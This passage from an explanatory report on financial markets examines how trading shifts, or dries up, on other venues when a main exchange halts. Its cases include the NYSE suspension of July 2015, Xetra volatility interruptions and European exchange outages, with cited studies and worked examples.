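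Some market participants suspected that this had cut sellers off from Arca's bids when they most needed buyers. ETFs seemed especially exposed because Arca was their main listing exchange and probably had a large share of the available bids for some funds.

The final report's figures show little sign that Arca lost orders. Its share of trading rose from 14.7% before the self-help declarations to 15.4% afterward, and it should have fallen if the declarations had cut off a large part of Arca's orders.

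Self-help had a small effect because it changed only how the declaring exchanges handled the orders they received. Most large brokers had their own connections to Arca and could keep sending orders there. The CFTC and SEC staff knew of no broker, and no other exchange, that had declared self-help against Arca before the indexes reached their lows. BATS and the National Stock Exchange declared it later.

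Nasdaq was also a minor source of Arca's orders. It filled most incoming orders from its own book and forwarded only those that could get a better price elsewhere. According to the final report, Nasdaq routed away 22 million shares, compared with 162 million sold on Arca. Even if all 22 million had gone to Arca, Arca's volume would have been only 14% higher.

An LRP affected many more orders than self-help did, because nobody could trade immediately against a slow NYSE bid. When Nasdaq declared self-help against Arca, only customers who relied on Nasdaq to forward their orders lost access to Arca's bids, which remained available to anyone who sent an order there directly.

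Some of those customers may have received worse prices than Arca was bidding. In a thinly traded ETF, a few hundred shares of bids on Arca could have let an order fill at an ordinary price instead of a stub quote, and an average across all securities would not reveal that.

But reaching Arca did not guarantee a reasonable price. Many sellers whose orders got through found that the buyers had left there too. Arca had to cancel 4,903 trades, about 44 for every 10,000 it handled between 2:40 and 3:00.

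## When traders move to the exchanges that stay open

It is hard to separate the effect of the slow mode on May 6, 2010 from the effect of the missing buyers. Other cases are easier to interpret because the NYSE stopped completely while trading continued on other venues. Economists have also had a theory of why traders switch markets since 1994.

### A model with two markets

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modeled the effects of circuit breakers, rules that halt trading, usually after a large price move. According to Tooma (2005), in *Still in Search for Answers*, a survey of the research, the basic model has these participants:

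- An informed trader privately knows something about the share's true value and trades to profit from it.
- Uninformed traders buy and sell for other reasons, such as needing cash. The model takes the size of their orders as given.
- A market maker sees the total of everyone else's orders, takes the other side and then sets the price. Market makers compete with one another and dislike risk.

Subrahmanyam first considered a single market, where traders who fear that a halt will lock them out trade earlier than they otherwise would. Their orders push the price further in the direction it was already moving, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

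There is some evidence that traders rush to trade when a halt looks likely. Tooma describes a laboratory study with nine small markets, in which participants traded more when a large price move could end trading for the rest of the period. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which trading and price swings increase sharply as a halt approaches, along with market data that support the model. *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2000) reports that sell orders became larger and more numerous in the minutes before a US market-wide halt in October 1997, and that buyers canceled more of their bids. But a steep fall in prices could have caused the same behavior without any threat of a halt.

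Subrahmanyam then added a second market, calling the more liquid of the two "dominant" and the less liquid one the "satellite". Chowdhry and Nanda (1991), in *Multimarket Trading and Market Liquidity*, had already shown why a share traded in several places tends to end up with one dominant market.

In Subrahmanyam's two-market model, a circuit breaker leads some traders to switch from the dominant market to the satellite market. Liquidity and price swings then decrease on the dominant market and increase on the satellite.

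### Why liquidity and price swings rise together

It may seem odd that a market can become more liquid and more volatile at the same time. A simplified calculation with the same kinds of traders shows how this can happen. In each market, the price moves in proportion to net orders:

**price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold)**

The number λ is the price impact of one share, so a liquid market has a low λ. An informed trader who knows that the share is worth d dollars more than its current price buys d ÷ 2λ shares, because a larger order would raise the price too much. Market makers know this, so they treat heavy buying as a sign of good news and raise the price. They also add a premium for the risk of holding the position. When these decisions are consistent with one another, the result is:

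**λ = Aσ²/4 + √((Aσ²/4)² + σ²/4U)**

**variance of the price change = σ²/2 + Aσ²λU/2**

Here σ² is the variance of the share's true value, U is the variance of the uninformed traders' combined orders, and A measures how much market makers dislike risk.

Suppose the share's value typically changes by $1, each uninformed trader typically buys or sells 1,000 shares, and A is 0.1 per $1,000. If 40 uninformed traders switch to the satellite, the two markets change as follows:

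| | Uninformed traders | Price impact of 1,000 shares | Typical price swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant market, before | 100 | 8.1 cents | 95 cents |
| Dominant market, after | 60 | 9.4 cents | 88 cents |
| Satellite market, before | 10 | 18.5 cents | 77 cents |
| Satellite market, after | 50 | 10.0 cents | 87 cents |

When more uninformed traders use the satellite, an order there is less likely to come from someone with private information, so each order moves the price less. But the market makers must also absorb many more orders. Because they dislike risk, they move the price further to be paid for holding the extra shares, and the total swing grows. If they didn't mind risk, A would be zero and the typical swing would be 71 cents on both markets, however many traders switched.

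In this calculation, each trader who switches to the satellite makes it a better place for the next one to trade. The opposite happened in the earlier example of 10,000 shares sold on two thin exchanges, because nobody replaced the bids that ran out. The model assumes that market makers keep quoting, so it doesn't describe a day like May 6 well.

### Before a halt or during one?

The circuit breaker in Subrahmanyam's two-market model closes both markets, so traders can switch to the satellite market only before a halt, when they see that one may be coming.

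One possible reason for moving to a satellite market that is about to close too is that the halt depends on the dominant market's price. A large sale on the dominant market brings the halt closer, while the same sale on the satellite does not, at least not directly. In *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the British government, Subrahmanyam argues that when price moves in one market trigger the halt, investors will move their trades to substitute markets, and the price swings will follow.

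Other researchers often cite the model for a different claim, that traders leave for other venues after only the main exchange has halted. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, by Clapham, Gomber and Panz, summarizes the model this way, although its own German data show that trading on other venues fell during such pauses. Subrahmanyam also believes that traders leave after such a halt. The British review predicts that if a multinational's shares stop trading in the Netherlands, "the volume is sure to migrate outside the EU" or to a dark pool.

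That prediction is reasonable, but the two-market result doesn't prove it, because it concerns movement before a halt that covers both markets. In a second review, *Harmonized circuit breakers* (2012), Subrahmanyam acknowledged that no laboratory experiment had yet tested whether an approaching halt sends trading to another market.

Closing every venue at once stops traders from switching during the halt, but in the model they switch beforehand, even though both markets will close. Subrahmanyam's first review recommends that halts cover several markets and depend on price moves on more than one exchange. The second condition would give traders less reason to switch early.

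Early switching also makes the leakage rate harder to measure. Suppose a market normally handles 100 trades an hour, but 20 of them move elsewhere in the hour before an expected halt. Someone who compares the halt with the hour before it will conclude that the market lost 80 trades, when it lost 100. The other venues' gain will look too small for the same reason.

### When the NYSE opened late

Delayed openings are a better test of what happens when only the main exchange is closed. The NYSE opens trading in each share with an auction, where the market maker sets one price for the orders that have built up. If there are far more buyers than sellers, or the reverse, the exchange can delay the opening while the market maker looks for traders to fill the gap. During the delay, other venues may already be trading the share.

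*When a halt is not a halt* (Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides, 2011) studied openings that the NYSE delayed because of such imbalances. Trading on other venues increased significantly during the delays, according to the summary by Clapham and colleagues. So at least some traders were unwilling to wait, and the leakage rate was above zero.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that traders who didn't wait for the NYSE to reopen faced extremely high trading costs and price swings on the other venues.

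Suppose a company reports excellent results overnight, and at 9:30 the NYSE has orders to buy 500,000 shares near yesterday's price of $30 but orders to sell only 100,000. The market maker delays the opening, but on another venue someone is offering 200 shares at $31.60. A buyer who takes that offer gets the shares immediately. If the NYSE then opens at $31.20, the buyer has paid an extra 40 cents a share, or about 1.3%, to avoid the wait, but if it opens at $32, the buyer has saved 40 cents a share.

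Everyone else knew only that $30 was probably too low, and from that purchase they can learn that somebody was willing to pay $31.60. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trades on other venues contributed significantly to finding a new price, and that trading conditions after the halt were better as a result.

The study also found that orders waiting on electronic communication networks (ECNs), private trading systems that display their orders, contained information about where the price was heading even before a halt began. During the halt, the imbalance between buyers and sellers on the ECNs shrank, and new orders accumulated around the price that the NYSE's reopening auction later set.

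The halt may not cause all of the high costs. The NYSE delays an opening because orders are badly out of balance, often after important news, and market makers would probably charge more on such a morning even if the exchange opened on time. The study is therefore more useful to a trader who wants to know the cost of trading elsewhere during a delay than to a regulator who wants to know how much of that cost the delay causes.

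Many traders also kept using the NYSE during its trading halts. Corwin and Lipson (2000), in *Order Flow and Liquidity around NYSE Trading Halts*, found that traders submitted and canceled more orders there during halts. When trading resumed, orders submitted during the halt made up a large part of the order book. The reopening price was a good predictor of later prices, which gave traders a reason to wait for it.

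Trading elsewhere has sometimes fallen during an NYSE halt. Clapham and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Fabozzi and Ma of trading between dealers in shares that the NYSE had halted. Dealers' volume fell, which would make the leakage rate negative, but prices there became more volatile. Prices can therefore become more volatile on the venues that stay open even if those venues gain no trades.

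When the NYSE opens a stock late, trading doesn't always move to another exchange first. On March 9, 2020, a day of panic about the coronavirus, the NYSE opened some shares late, including those of two restaurant companies. Chipotle first traded on NYSE Arca, 84 seconds after the market's normal opening time, according to IEX, another US exchange. Yum! Brands, which owns KFC and Taco Bell, had no regular trade until the NYSE's opening auction at 9:51:33, although it could have traded on other exchanges for about four minutes before a market-wide halt began at 9:34:13.

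### Where trading went on July 8, 2015

On July 8, 2015, a technical problem led the NYSE to suspend trading in all shares from 11:32 a.m. to 3:10 p.m., more than half the trading day. Because the cause was technical rather than a market crash or news about particular companies, the suspension comes close to an experiment in removing one large exchange.

According to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth* (2016), investors traded $87.3 billion of NYSE-listed shares that day, within the daily range of $65 billion to $126 billion from January to July. Volume in these shares rose unusually sharply at other venues, especially the other exchanges. Nasdaq attracted much of the trading, and the exchanges NYSE Arca, BATS and EDGX also gained market share. The SEC concluded that traders had moved to other exchanges.

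If total trading stayed the same, the leakage rate would be 1, but a normal daily total is weak evidence of this by itself. Suppose the NYSE usually handles a quarter of the trading in its listed shares, and 45% of the day's trading usually falls in the hours it was closed. Even if none of the NYSE's share of that trading had moved to other venues, the day's volume would have dropped by only about 11%. A total of $98 billion would have fallen to $87 billion, and both are well within the normal range.

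The change in other exchanges' market share is also less informative than it looks. When one exchange closes, the others' percentages rise automatically, even if they don't gain a single trade. The share of trading that takes place off the exchanges is more useful, as this invented hour of trading shows:

| | Normal hour | NYSE shut, nothing moves | NYSE shut, everything moves to other exchanges |
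|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | $2.5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Other exchanges | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Off exchanges | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Total | $10.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Other exchanges' share | 40% | 53% | 65% |
| Off-exchange share | 35% | 47% | 35% |

The SEC found that the off-exchange share of trading was not much different from other days in 2015. That share would have jumped if none of the NYSE's lost trading had moved to other exchanges. As long as dealers and dark pools did roughly their usual amount of business, the steady share suggests that nearly all of the lost trading moved there.

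The timing of trades supports the same conclusion. Under the assumptions above, if no trading had moved to other venues, the hours of the suspension would have accounted for only 38% of the day's trading instead of 45%. The SEC found no conclusive evidence of an unusual pattern. Traders don't seem to have rushed to trade after the NYSE reopened, which they would have done if many had waited.

A leakage rate near 1 is therefore a good but inexact estimate. The SEC noted that total trading might have been higher without the suspension. If trades equal to just 2% of a normal day's volume had disappeared, the rate would have been about 0.8, and daily totals vary so much that a 2% gap would be very hard to spot.

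### The NYSE did not win its share back that afternoon

The NYSE reopened at 3:10, but many traders continued to trade elsewhere. Its share of trading stayed low until the regular session ended at 4:00.

Perhaps brokers that had removed the NYSE from their order routers saw little reason to hurry back. Other exchanges were working well, so a broker would lose little by staying away for another 50 minutes. If it switched back too early and the NYSE failed again, some of its orders might get stuck, which could harm its customers.

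Before the suspension began, the NYSE's share was also lower than on the surrounding days. Measuring the exchange's loss only from 11:32 to 3:10 therefore leaves out trades it lost earlier and later that day.

### Trading moved, but it became more expensive

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer, and someone who buys a share and immediately sells it again loses that amount. Between 11:24 and 11:43, the average spread for NYSE-listed shares rose 47%, from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the share's price), according to the SEC. The cost of buying and immediately selling $10,000 of shares therefore rose from $18.30 to $26.90 on average.

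By comparison, the average spread in Nasdaq-listed shares rose by only 1.7% over the same 19 minutes and fell to new lows for the day by noon. Spreads in NYSE-listed shares stayed high for about 75 minutes after the suspension began, and their average did not return to its earlier level until the NYSE reopened.

The SEC counted the companies with a market value below $1.14 billion as small and those above $6.5 billion as large.

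| Company size | NYSE-listed spread, 11:24 | NYSE-listed spread, 11:43 | NYSE-listed increase | Nasdaq-listed increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 41.9 basis points | 63.2 basis points | 51% | 2% |
| Medium | 11.4 basis points | 15.6 basis points | 37% | 9% |
| Large | 4.50 basis points | 5.97 basis points | 33% | 8% |

The round-trip cost of trading a $10,000 position rose by $21.30 for a small company's stock and by $1.47 for a large company's. The increase for large companies didn't last, and their spreads over the whole suspension were about the same as in the 90 minutes before it. Spreads for small companies stayed high for most of the suspension.

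Less stock was also available at the best prices. The SEC measures this as inside depth, which is the dollar value of shares bid for at the best bid plus the value of shares offered at the best offer. For NYSE-listed shares, average inside depth fell 20% over the same 19 minutes, from $87,659 to $69,712. At its lowest point, six minutes into the suspension, it was $60,469, or 31% below the starting level. Depth in Nasdaq-listed shares fell by 3%.

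### Large and small companies lost different things

Large companies accounted for the drop in depth. Depth for medium-sized companies had recovered by 12:30, and depth for small companies increased during most of the suspension. At first this seems to contradict the spreads, which suggest small companies suffered most.

SEC data from normal days explain the difference. From January to July, the NYSE had a quote at the best price more than 70% of the time, compared with over 60% for Nasdaq and over 50% for Arca. The NYSE was the only exchange at the best price for 7% to 11% of the day on average. This figure was 10% to 25% for the least traded 30% of stocks and less than 3% for the most traded 10%.

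This invented example shows what happens to the best bid in each case when the NYSE's quotes disappear:

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE bid | 500 shares at $60.00 | 100 shares at $20.00 |
| Nasdaq bid | 400 shares at $60.00 | 300 shares at $19.96 |
| Best bid with the NYSE open | 900 shares at $60.00 | 100 shares at $20.00 |
| Best bid with the NYSE shut | 400 shares at $60.00 | 300 shares at $19.96 |

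The large company's best bid is still $60.00, because Nasdaq has a matching bid, but fewer shares can trade at that price. The reduction matters a good deal to someone selling 900 shares but hardly at all to someone selling 100. The small company's best bid falls four cents to $19.96. The depth at the best bid triples to 300 shares, but this doesn't help anyone, because the bids for those 300 shares were already there.

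The loss of the NYSE's quotes can therefore explain much of the pattern, even if no trader on another exchange changed an order. Some did post new orders over time. According to a longer version of the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth*, average depth in NYSE-listed shares first returned to its earlier level at 1:46 p.m., while the NYSE was still closed. Traders who wanted to trade immediately could switch exchanges at once, but waiting bids and offers took more than two hours to make up for the missing NYSE quotes.

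Unlike on May 6, 2010, Nasdaq-listed stocks traded almost normally, which suggests that market makers were still willing to trade. The SEC left only four stocks out of its spread figures because price limits had halted them for some or all of the day. The NYSE's absence made trading somewhat more expensive, but the remaining bids were close to the usual price.

### Who sets the closing price?

The leakage rate measures only trading, but exchanges also set prices that others rely on. The NYSE's closing auction sets the official closing price of its listed shares, which investment funds use to value their holdings. Trades on Nasdaq and BATS don't automatically produce an agreed replacement for that price.

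The NYSE reopened 50 minutes before the close on July 8, so nobody had to find another way to calculate closing prices. After a later software failure at the exchange, many traders again wondered how anyone would calculate them if the NYSE could not reopen in time, according to Markets Media. The affected shares kept trading elsewhere throughout that failure. But closing prices did not come up on the NYSE's call with its members about the problem, because trading on the NYSE had resumed before 4 p.m.

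## When traders wait for the halted exchange instead

When the NYSE suspended trading in July 2015, most of the lost trading moved to other exchanges. But in Germany, when the main exchange interrupts trading in a share for a couple of minutes, traders usually stop nearly all trading in it everywhere, although they are free to use other venues.

### What happens when Xetra interrupts trading

Shares in Germany's largest companies trade mainly on Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic trading system. If a share's price moves too far too fast, Xetra starts a volatility interruption, during which it stops matching orders continuously and collects them for an auction. After two minutes plus a random period of up to 30 seconds, it fills all the matching orders at a single price and resumes normal trading. Deutsche Börse keeps the price limits secret, so traders can't tell exactly when an interruption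 is coming.

Clapham and colleagues studied these interruptions in the 30 shares of the DAX index from January 2011 to September 2015. They found 3,048 interruptions and analyzed 2,337, excluding most of the others because they were too close to a scheduled auction or another interruption. Three rival venues, Chi-X, Turquoise and BATS, stayed open during the interruptions. These venues rejected orders priced far from the market but had no circuit breakers. Together with Xetra, they handled about 99% of the trading on public order books in these shares.

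| Average per interruption | 15 minutes before | During | 15 minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on Xetra, per minute | €630,000 | €220,000 | €740,000 |
| Trading on the three rivals, per minute | €320,000 | €40,000 | €350,000 |
| Xetra's market share | 66% | 79% | 68% |
| Rivals' bid-ask spread, in basis points | 10.0 | 41.0 | 10.9 |
| Rivals' orders close to the current price | €290,000 | €50,000 | €250,000 |

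The rivals' turnover fell by 86% and their spread roughly quadrupled. Xetra's market share rose even though its own trading fell by almost two-thirds, because trading elsewhere fell even more. (The 79% is an average of the shares in individual interruptions, so it doesn't exactly match the turnover figures.)

Trading fell by €410,000 a minute on Xetra and by €280,000 a minute on its rivals. The leakage rate was therefore −280 ÷ 410, or about −0.7. For every €100 of trading that Xetra lost, venues that were still open lost about €70.

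Xetra's €220,000 comes from a single trade, the auction at the end of the interruption, since nobody could trade there until then. Without that trade, Xetra's loss is the full €630,000 and the rate is about −0.4, so the rate is negative either way.

Most of the missing trading seems to have been delayed rather than lost. An interruption of two and a quarter minutes removed about €1.6 million of trading on the four venues. In the next 15 minutes, trading on those venues was about €2.1 million higher than in the 15 minutes before the interruption. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, since people trade more in a share that has just moved sharply.

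Gomber and colleagues had already found, in data from 2009, that trading did not move to the largest rival venues, which were much smaller then. The rivals' normal turnover around interruptions rose by 77% from 2011 to 2015, but their turnover still almost vanished whenever Xetra interrupted trading.

Clapham and colleagues also found that the shift toward Xetra was larger in shares whose trading was usually more spread across venues. They call this counterintuitive, but some of it may be arithmetic. If trading on the rivals falls almost to zero in every share, Xetra's market share must rise most where the rivals usually had the most trading. Still, the result shows that large rivals were not enough to keep trading going.

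### Hidden circuit breakers

The German pattern also appears in other European countries. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, covers 8,896 halts on 20 trading venues between April and December 2016. Many of the shares traded on several venues, so the researchers could compare the effects of a halt on the main venue with those of a halt on a smaller one.

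When the main exchange halted trading in a share, traders on the smaller venues canceled more than twice as many orders as they submitted. The typical spread there widened from 40 to 110 basis points. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" circuit breaker, because trading largely stops on a venue that is officially open.

When a smaller venue halted instead, traders submitted 28% more orders to the main exchange, and spreads there did not change. New orders on the main exchange dropped by about half once the smaller venue reopened. This is consistent with traders treating the main exchange as a replacement for the smaller venues, but not the other way around. Not every order leads to a trade, so the 28% can't be converted into a leakage rate.

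Two outages at smaller exchanges fit this pattern. Direct Edge, a US exchange with no listings of its own, failed in July 2015 with no significant effect on liquidity. When Chi-X failed in Australia in June 2014, leaving only the main exchange, spreads narrowed by 28%.

Volatility on the smaller venues also fell while the main exchange was halted, by 36% on Xetra's rivals and by about 70% in the ESMA study. Fabozzi and Ma, by contrast, found that dealers' prices became more volatile during NYSE halts.

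The calm in European prices may not mean much. Guillaumie and colleagues measured volatility from the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which doesn't move if nobody changes an order. Clapham and colleagues measured it from completed trades on the rival venues, which fell from 51 a minute before the interruption to about eight. Even if the price looked calm, someone who had to sell faced a spread four times as wide.

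Fabozzi and Ma did not think the greater volatility justified halting the dealers too. Off-exchange prices still moved unpredictably, and traders could not easily profit by buying in one place and selling in another, which suggests the prices were still reasonable.

### Outages that last for hours

Traders may wait for Xetra only because two minutes is a short time. European exchanges have also had technical failures that lasted for hours, so this explanation can be tested.

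In *Market Fragmentation*, Degryse, Hagströmer and Landsberg (2025) studied 12 outages between 2018 and 2024 at the main exchanges for shares listed in Germany, Britain, Switzerland, the Nordic countries and the Euronext countries, which include France and the Netherlands. The outages lasted from one hour to just over five, with a median of about three. The researchers compared each affected share with a similar one whose main exchange was still open.

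Trading in the affected shares fell by 96% across the main exchanges and their largest rivals combined. The average quoted spread widened from 13 to 146 basis points. The few people who still traded paid an average spread of 24 basis points, up from the usual 11. This was well below the quoted spread, probably because they traded only where they could find a reasonable price.

Investors would normally have traded €12.3 billion of these shares during the outages, but they traded only €0.5 billion. If the main exchanges normally handle 60% of this trading, they lost €7.4 billion of trading, while trading on the rivals fell from €4.9 billion to €0.5 billion. The leakage rate would then be about −0.6, close to the rate for Xetra's two-minute interruptions.

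Traders seem to have made up about 60% of the turnover missing during the outages at other times that day, mostly after the exchanges reopened. Turnover for the whole day was still €4.7 billion below normal, which accounts for the other 40%. Spreads took about two hours to return to normal.

The best-known of these failures took place at Euronext on October 19, 2020. A fault in third-party software halted all its share and derivatives trading at 9:48 a.m., according to Euronext's *More info about 19 October 2020 market status*. Normal trading in its shares resumed at 12:45 p.m., according to *Trading in Euronext instruments trading resumed* (2020), a notice from the rival venue Equiduct. Finadium's *Research dives into Euronext market outage as case study for reforms* describes how essentially all trading stopped in between, even though the rival venues were open.

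Euronext's market share for the day barely changed, even though it had been closed for several hours. *Building resilience in EU equity markets*, a paper by the large trading firm Optiver, reports the same for Xetra's outage on July 1, 2020. Total trading in the shares listed on the closed exchange fell. If trading had moved to rival venues instead, the closed exchange's market share would have dropped sharply.

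On October 13, 2010, human error halted NYSE Euronext's exchanges less than an hour before the close. Mondo Visione's *BATS Europe Study* (2010) reports no significant shift to three rival venues, where trading continued at close to its normal level. That would make the leakage rate roughly zero. BATS, one of those rivals, produced the analysis and had an interest in showing that its market worked without the main exchange.

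Finextra's *The Emmental Enigma*, an undated blog post, describes an outage of a few hours at the Swiss exchange. The number of trades in large Swiss shares fell by about 30% that day. Four rival venues traded as much as usual or more, and off-exchange trading rose by 46%. If the other venues would otherwise have had a normal day, the leakage rate was above zero. Both examples are single days, but they show that European trading does not always stop when the main exchange does.

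### Why an open venue needs the closed one

Much of the trading on smaller venues depends on market makers. An invented example shows what a market maker loses when the main exchange stops.

Suppose a share trades at around €100. A market maker bids €99.95 and offers €100.05 on Chi-X, and someone sells it 1,000 shares at €99.95. The market maker doesn't want to keep them, so if the best bid on Xetra is €99.96, its computer immediately sells the shares there and makes €10.

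Now suppose Xetra has just started an auction. The firm has to keep the 1,000 shares for up to two and a half minutes, or find another buyer on a venue where few remain. If the auction price is €99.60, the firm loses €350. Even if it had bid only €99.80, it would have lost €200. Xetra publishes a provisional price during the auction, but traders can still cancel the orders that price is based on. The firm can protect itself by bidding much lower, bidding for fewer shares or leaving the market until Xetra resumes normal trading.

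Someone selling €10,000 of shares on a rival venue normally loses about €5 to the difference between the midpoint and the best bid, and about €20 during an interruption. The auction has no bid-ask spread, so a seller who waits two minutes avoids that cost. The price may change in the meantime, but it could rise as well as fall, so most sellers have little reason to sell immediately.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and often, rely especially on being able to buy on one venue and sell on another. Clapham and colleagues cite figures showing that these firms accounted for 30% to 49% of trades in European markets but only 3% of trades in auctions. They also found that, during interruptions, trading concentrated more on Xetra in shares where these firms were more active. This evidence is indirect because they estimated the firms' activity from the number of orders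 submitted per completed trade.

#### Evidence from government bonds

Two of the German outages offer a better test. On April 14 and July 1, 2020, the faults that stopped Xetra also stopped Eurex, Deutsche Börse's futures exchange. Traders could no longer buy or sell government bond futures, which are contracts to trade a bond later at a price agreed now. The bonds themselves trade on other venues, which were all still open.

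Kerssenfischer and Helmus found in *Outages in sovereign bond markets* that bond trading fell sharply when the futures market went down. On the main electronic platform for dealers, tradable quotes for German, French and Spanish bonds disappeared almost completely. Indicative prices from three data companies stopped updating. When bond trading platforms failed on other days, the futures market was hardly affected.

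The study also helps explain why dealers, mostly large banks, cut back their trading. They may no longer have known what the bonds were worth, or they may have withdrawn because they could no longer use futures to hedge against a fall in price. The trades they still made were at reasonable prices, so they seem to have known roughly what the bonds were worth. But they largely stopped buying bonds that they would have to hold until another customer wanted them, which suggests that losing the hedge was enough to make them withdraw. Their customers had to trade with one another instead, often at prices far from fair value.

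Trading in Spanish futures was worth only about 1% as much as trading in Spanish bonds, but quotes for the bonds still almost vanished. A venue's share of trading can therefore be a poor measure of how much other venues depend on it. Dealers in Spanish bonds may have been relying on the much larger market in German futures.

#### Software and habits that depend on the main exchange

Optiver lists several more reasons why European trading stops. Many trading programs set their prices relative to the best bid or offer on the main exchange and can't work without one. Some dark pools have the same problem, because the rules that let them hide orders require them to use the main market's price. Some firms can't clear and settle trades made on other venues.

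These obstacles don't explain everything, because some traders seem to have chosen not to trade. European rules also let investors arrange very large trades without displaying the orders first, and those trades don't need a price from the main exchange. In the shares that Degryse and colleagues studied, such trades averaged about €263,000 a minute before the outages and fell to zero in the middle three-fifths of the outages.

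Traders may wait partly because they expect everyone else to stop. Optiver explains that trading usually dries up when a main exchange fails, so brokers and market makers program their software to stop too, which makes trading dry up again the next time. A market maker that keeps quoting alone may end up trading only with people who know something it doesn't, and it will struggle to sell whatever it buys.

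Banks and trading firms have discussed a joint protocol for moving to other venues during an outage. WatersTechnology's *Banks and HFTs team up to solve exchange outage dilemma* describes it as a possible "gentlemen's agreement" to overcome the disadvantage of moving first. In 2025, three industry associations were still urging the exchanges to fully implement their own outage protocols (AFME, *Exchange Outages Highlight Need for Stronger Action on Market Outage Protocols*).

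### Why did trading move in the United States?

The German and American results could differ for many reasons. This table compares the main cases:

| Stoppage | Length | Auction under way? | Cause | Main venue's usual share | Trading elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xetra interruptions, 2011–2015 | About 2 minutes | Yes | Sharp price move | 66% | Fell 86% |
| European outages, 2018–2024 | 1 to 5 hours | No | Technical | About 40% to 62% | Almost stopped |
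| NYSE late openings, 2002–2005 | Varied | Yes | Unbalanced orders, often after news | About 79% (January 2005) | Rose |
| NYSE suspension, July 2015 | 3 hours 38 minutes | No | Technical | About 25% (October 2009) | Rose to replace most of the loss |

The length of the stoppage doesn't explain the difference. European traders waited during outages of two minutes and of several hours, while American traders moved to other venues during a suspension of similar length. European traders also mostly kept waiting as time passed. Large private trades were still worth only about €6,400 a minute in the final fifth of an outage.

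An auction gives traders a reason to wait, which probably explains why Xetra kept some trading during its interruptions. But traders also waited during European outages, when there was no auction to join, so an auction isn't necessary. It isn't always enough either. When the NYSE opened late, trading elsewhere rose even though the NYSE was preparing an auction.

Traders also wait when there has been no price shock. Most of the European outages began with a software fault. Clapham and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that trading on rival venues falls significantly during the auction Xetra schedules in the middle of each day.

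Uncertainty about the price makes the effect stronger. Seven of the 12 European outages prevented the main exchange from setting an opening price. The estimates by Degryse and colleagues imply that spreads, relative to those of similar shares elsewhere, became about 22 times as wide in those cases and about 4.5 times as wide when the exchange failed after opening. The second figure is close to the fourfold increase on Xetra's rivals, even though Xetra's interruptions followed a price shock and lasted only two minutes.

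During Xetra's interruptions, rival venues kept more of their trading on days when many shares were interrupted. Clapham and colleagues suggest that the effects of a market-wide event are easier to judge than a sudden move in one share. Traders can estimate an interrupted share's value from other companies' shares and index futures, but these are less useful when an event affects only one company.

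**Dominance.** The NYSE handled a much smaller part of the trading in its listed shares in 2015 than Xetra did in German shares. The NYSE's rivals usually matched or beat its best prices, so when it halted, traders could still see a reliable price for most large companies.

Within Europe, however, having a somewhat less dominant main exchange didn't help. Degryse and colleagues found that spreads widened about 30% more in the third of shares whose trading was most spread out across venues than in the rest. Shares with one large rival venue, handling at least 22% of trading, did no better.

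This doesn't rule out a threshold. The European shares averaged 0.54 on the index of how widely trading is spread, compared with 0.816 for NYSE-listed shares in 2014. The European sample may have included few shares whose trading was spread widely enough to show what happens at the American level. Clapham and colleagues also think that if trading spreads beyond some point, traders might no longer agree on one main market, and halts might then need to be coordinated across venues.

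The late openings are harder to explain this way. At the time, the NYSE was even more dominant than Xetra, but trading on other venues still rose. One possible reason is that orders on the electronic networks already contained useful information about the price. Another is that the news behind a late opening increased trading everywhere, so some of the extra trades would have happened even if the NYSE had opened on time.

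Traders may wait partly because they can't hedge. Some European outages also closed the futures market, as happened at Euronext in October 2020 and in Germany in April and July 2020. The NYSE's failure in 2015 didn't affect the Chicago exchange where US index futures trade, so market makers could still protect themselves against a fall in the whole market. But the loss of futures trading can't be the whole explanation, because trading on Xetra's rivals also dries up during ordinary interruptions, when index futures are available.

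US brokers are used to dealing with many exchanges, partly because of the order protection rule, and US venues send their prices to a common data feed. In Europe, most traders watch the main exchange and can't easily see what is happening elsewhere, as market consultant Niki Beattie explains in Marketplace's *When stock exchanges malfunction, what keeps total chaos from taking hold?* (2020).

To test whether better connections helped, Degryse and colleagues looked for nearly simultaneous trades in the same share on several venues, a sign that brokers were using order routers. Shares with more of this trading fared worse during an outage. Spreads became about four times as wide in the fifth of shares with the least of it and about 39 times as wide in the fifth with the most.

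The researchers suspect that the routers stopped working because they relied on data from the main exchange. An Australian regulator found something similar when brokers there couldn't send orders to the alternative market during an outage. A connection to another venue helps little if the software that chooses where to send orders needs prices from the failed one. In Global Trading's *Markets without makers*, an executive at the exchange operator Cboe therefore advises firms to find and fix any systems that depend on a single venue's data.

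The test therefore doesn't show whether American rules would help in Europe. The order protection rule can't fully explain the American results, because the SEC adopted it only in 2005, and most of the late openings that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied happened before it could have any effect. US traders already had a common data feed by then.

Comparing the two continents can't separate the effect of an exchange's dominance from the effects of routing rules and shared data, because all three differ. If the SEC abolishes the order protection rule, the next long failure at a large US exchange may help separate them. If trading still moves to other venues, the rule was probably not essential, although brokers could keep using the connections and software they built under the rule for years after it ends.

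## Futures and funds that trade on while shares are halted

A trader who can't sell a share on any venue may still be able to sell something whose price moves with it. Two common choices are index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index of shares, and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that hold those shares. Futures on the main US share index, the S&P 500, trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which has a different regulator from the stock exchanges. On several occasions one market has stopped trading while the other continued.

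### What ties futures to shares

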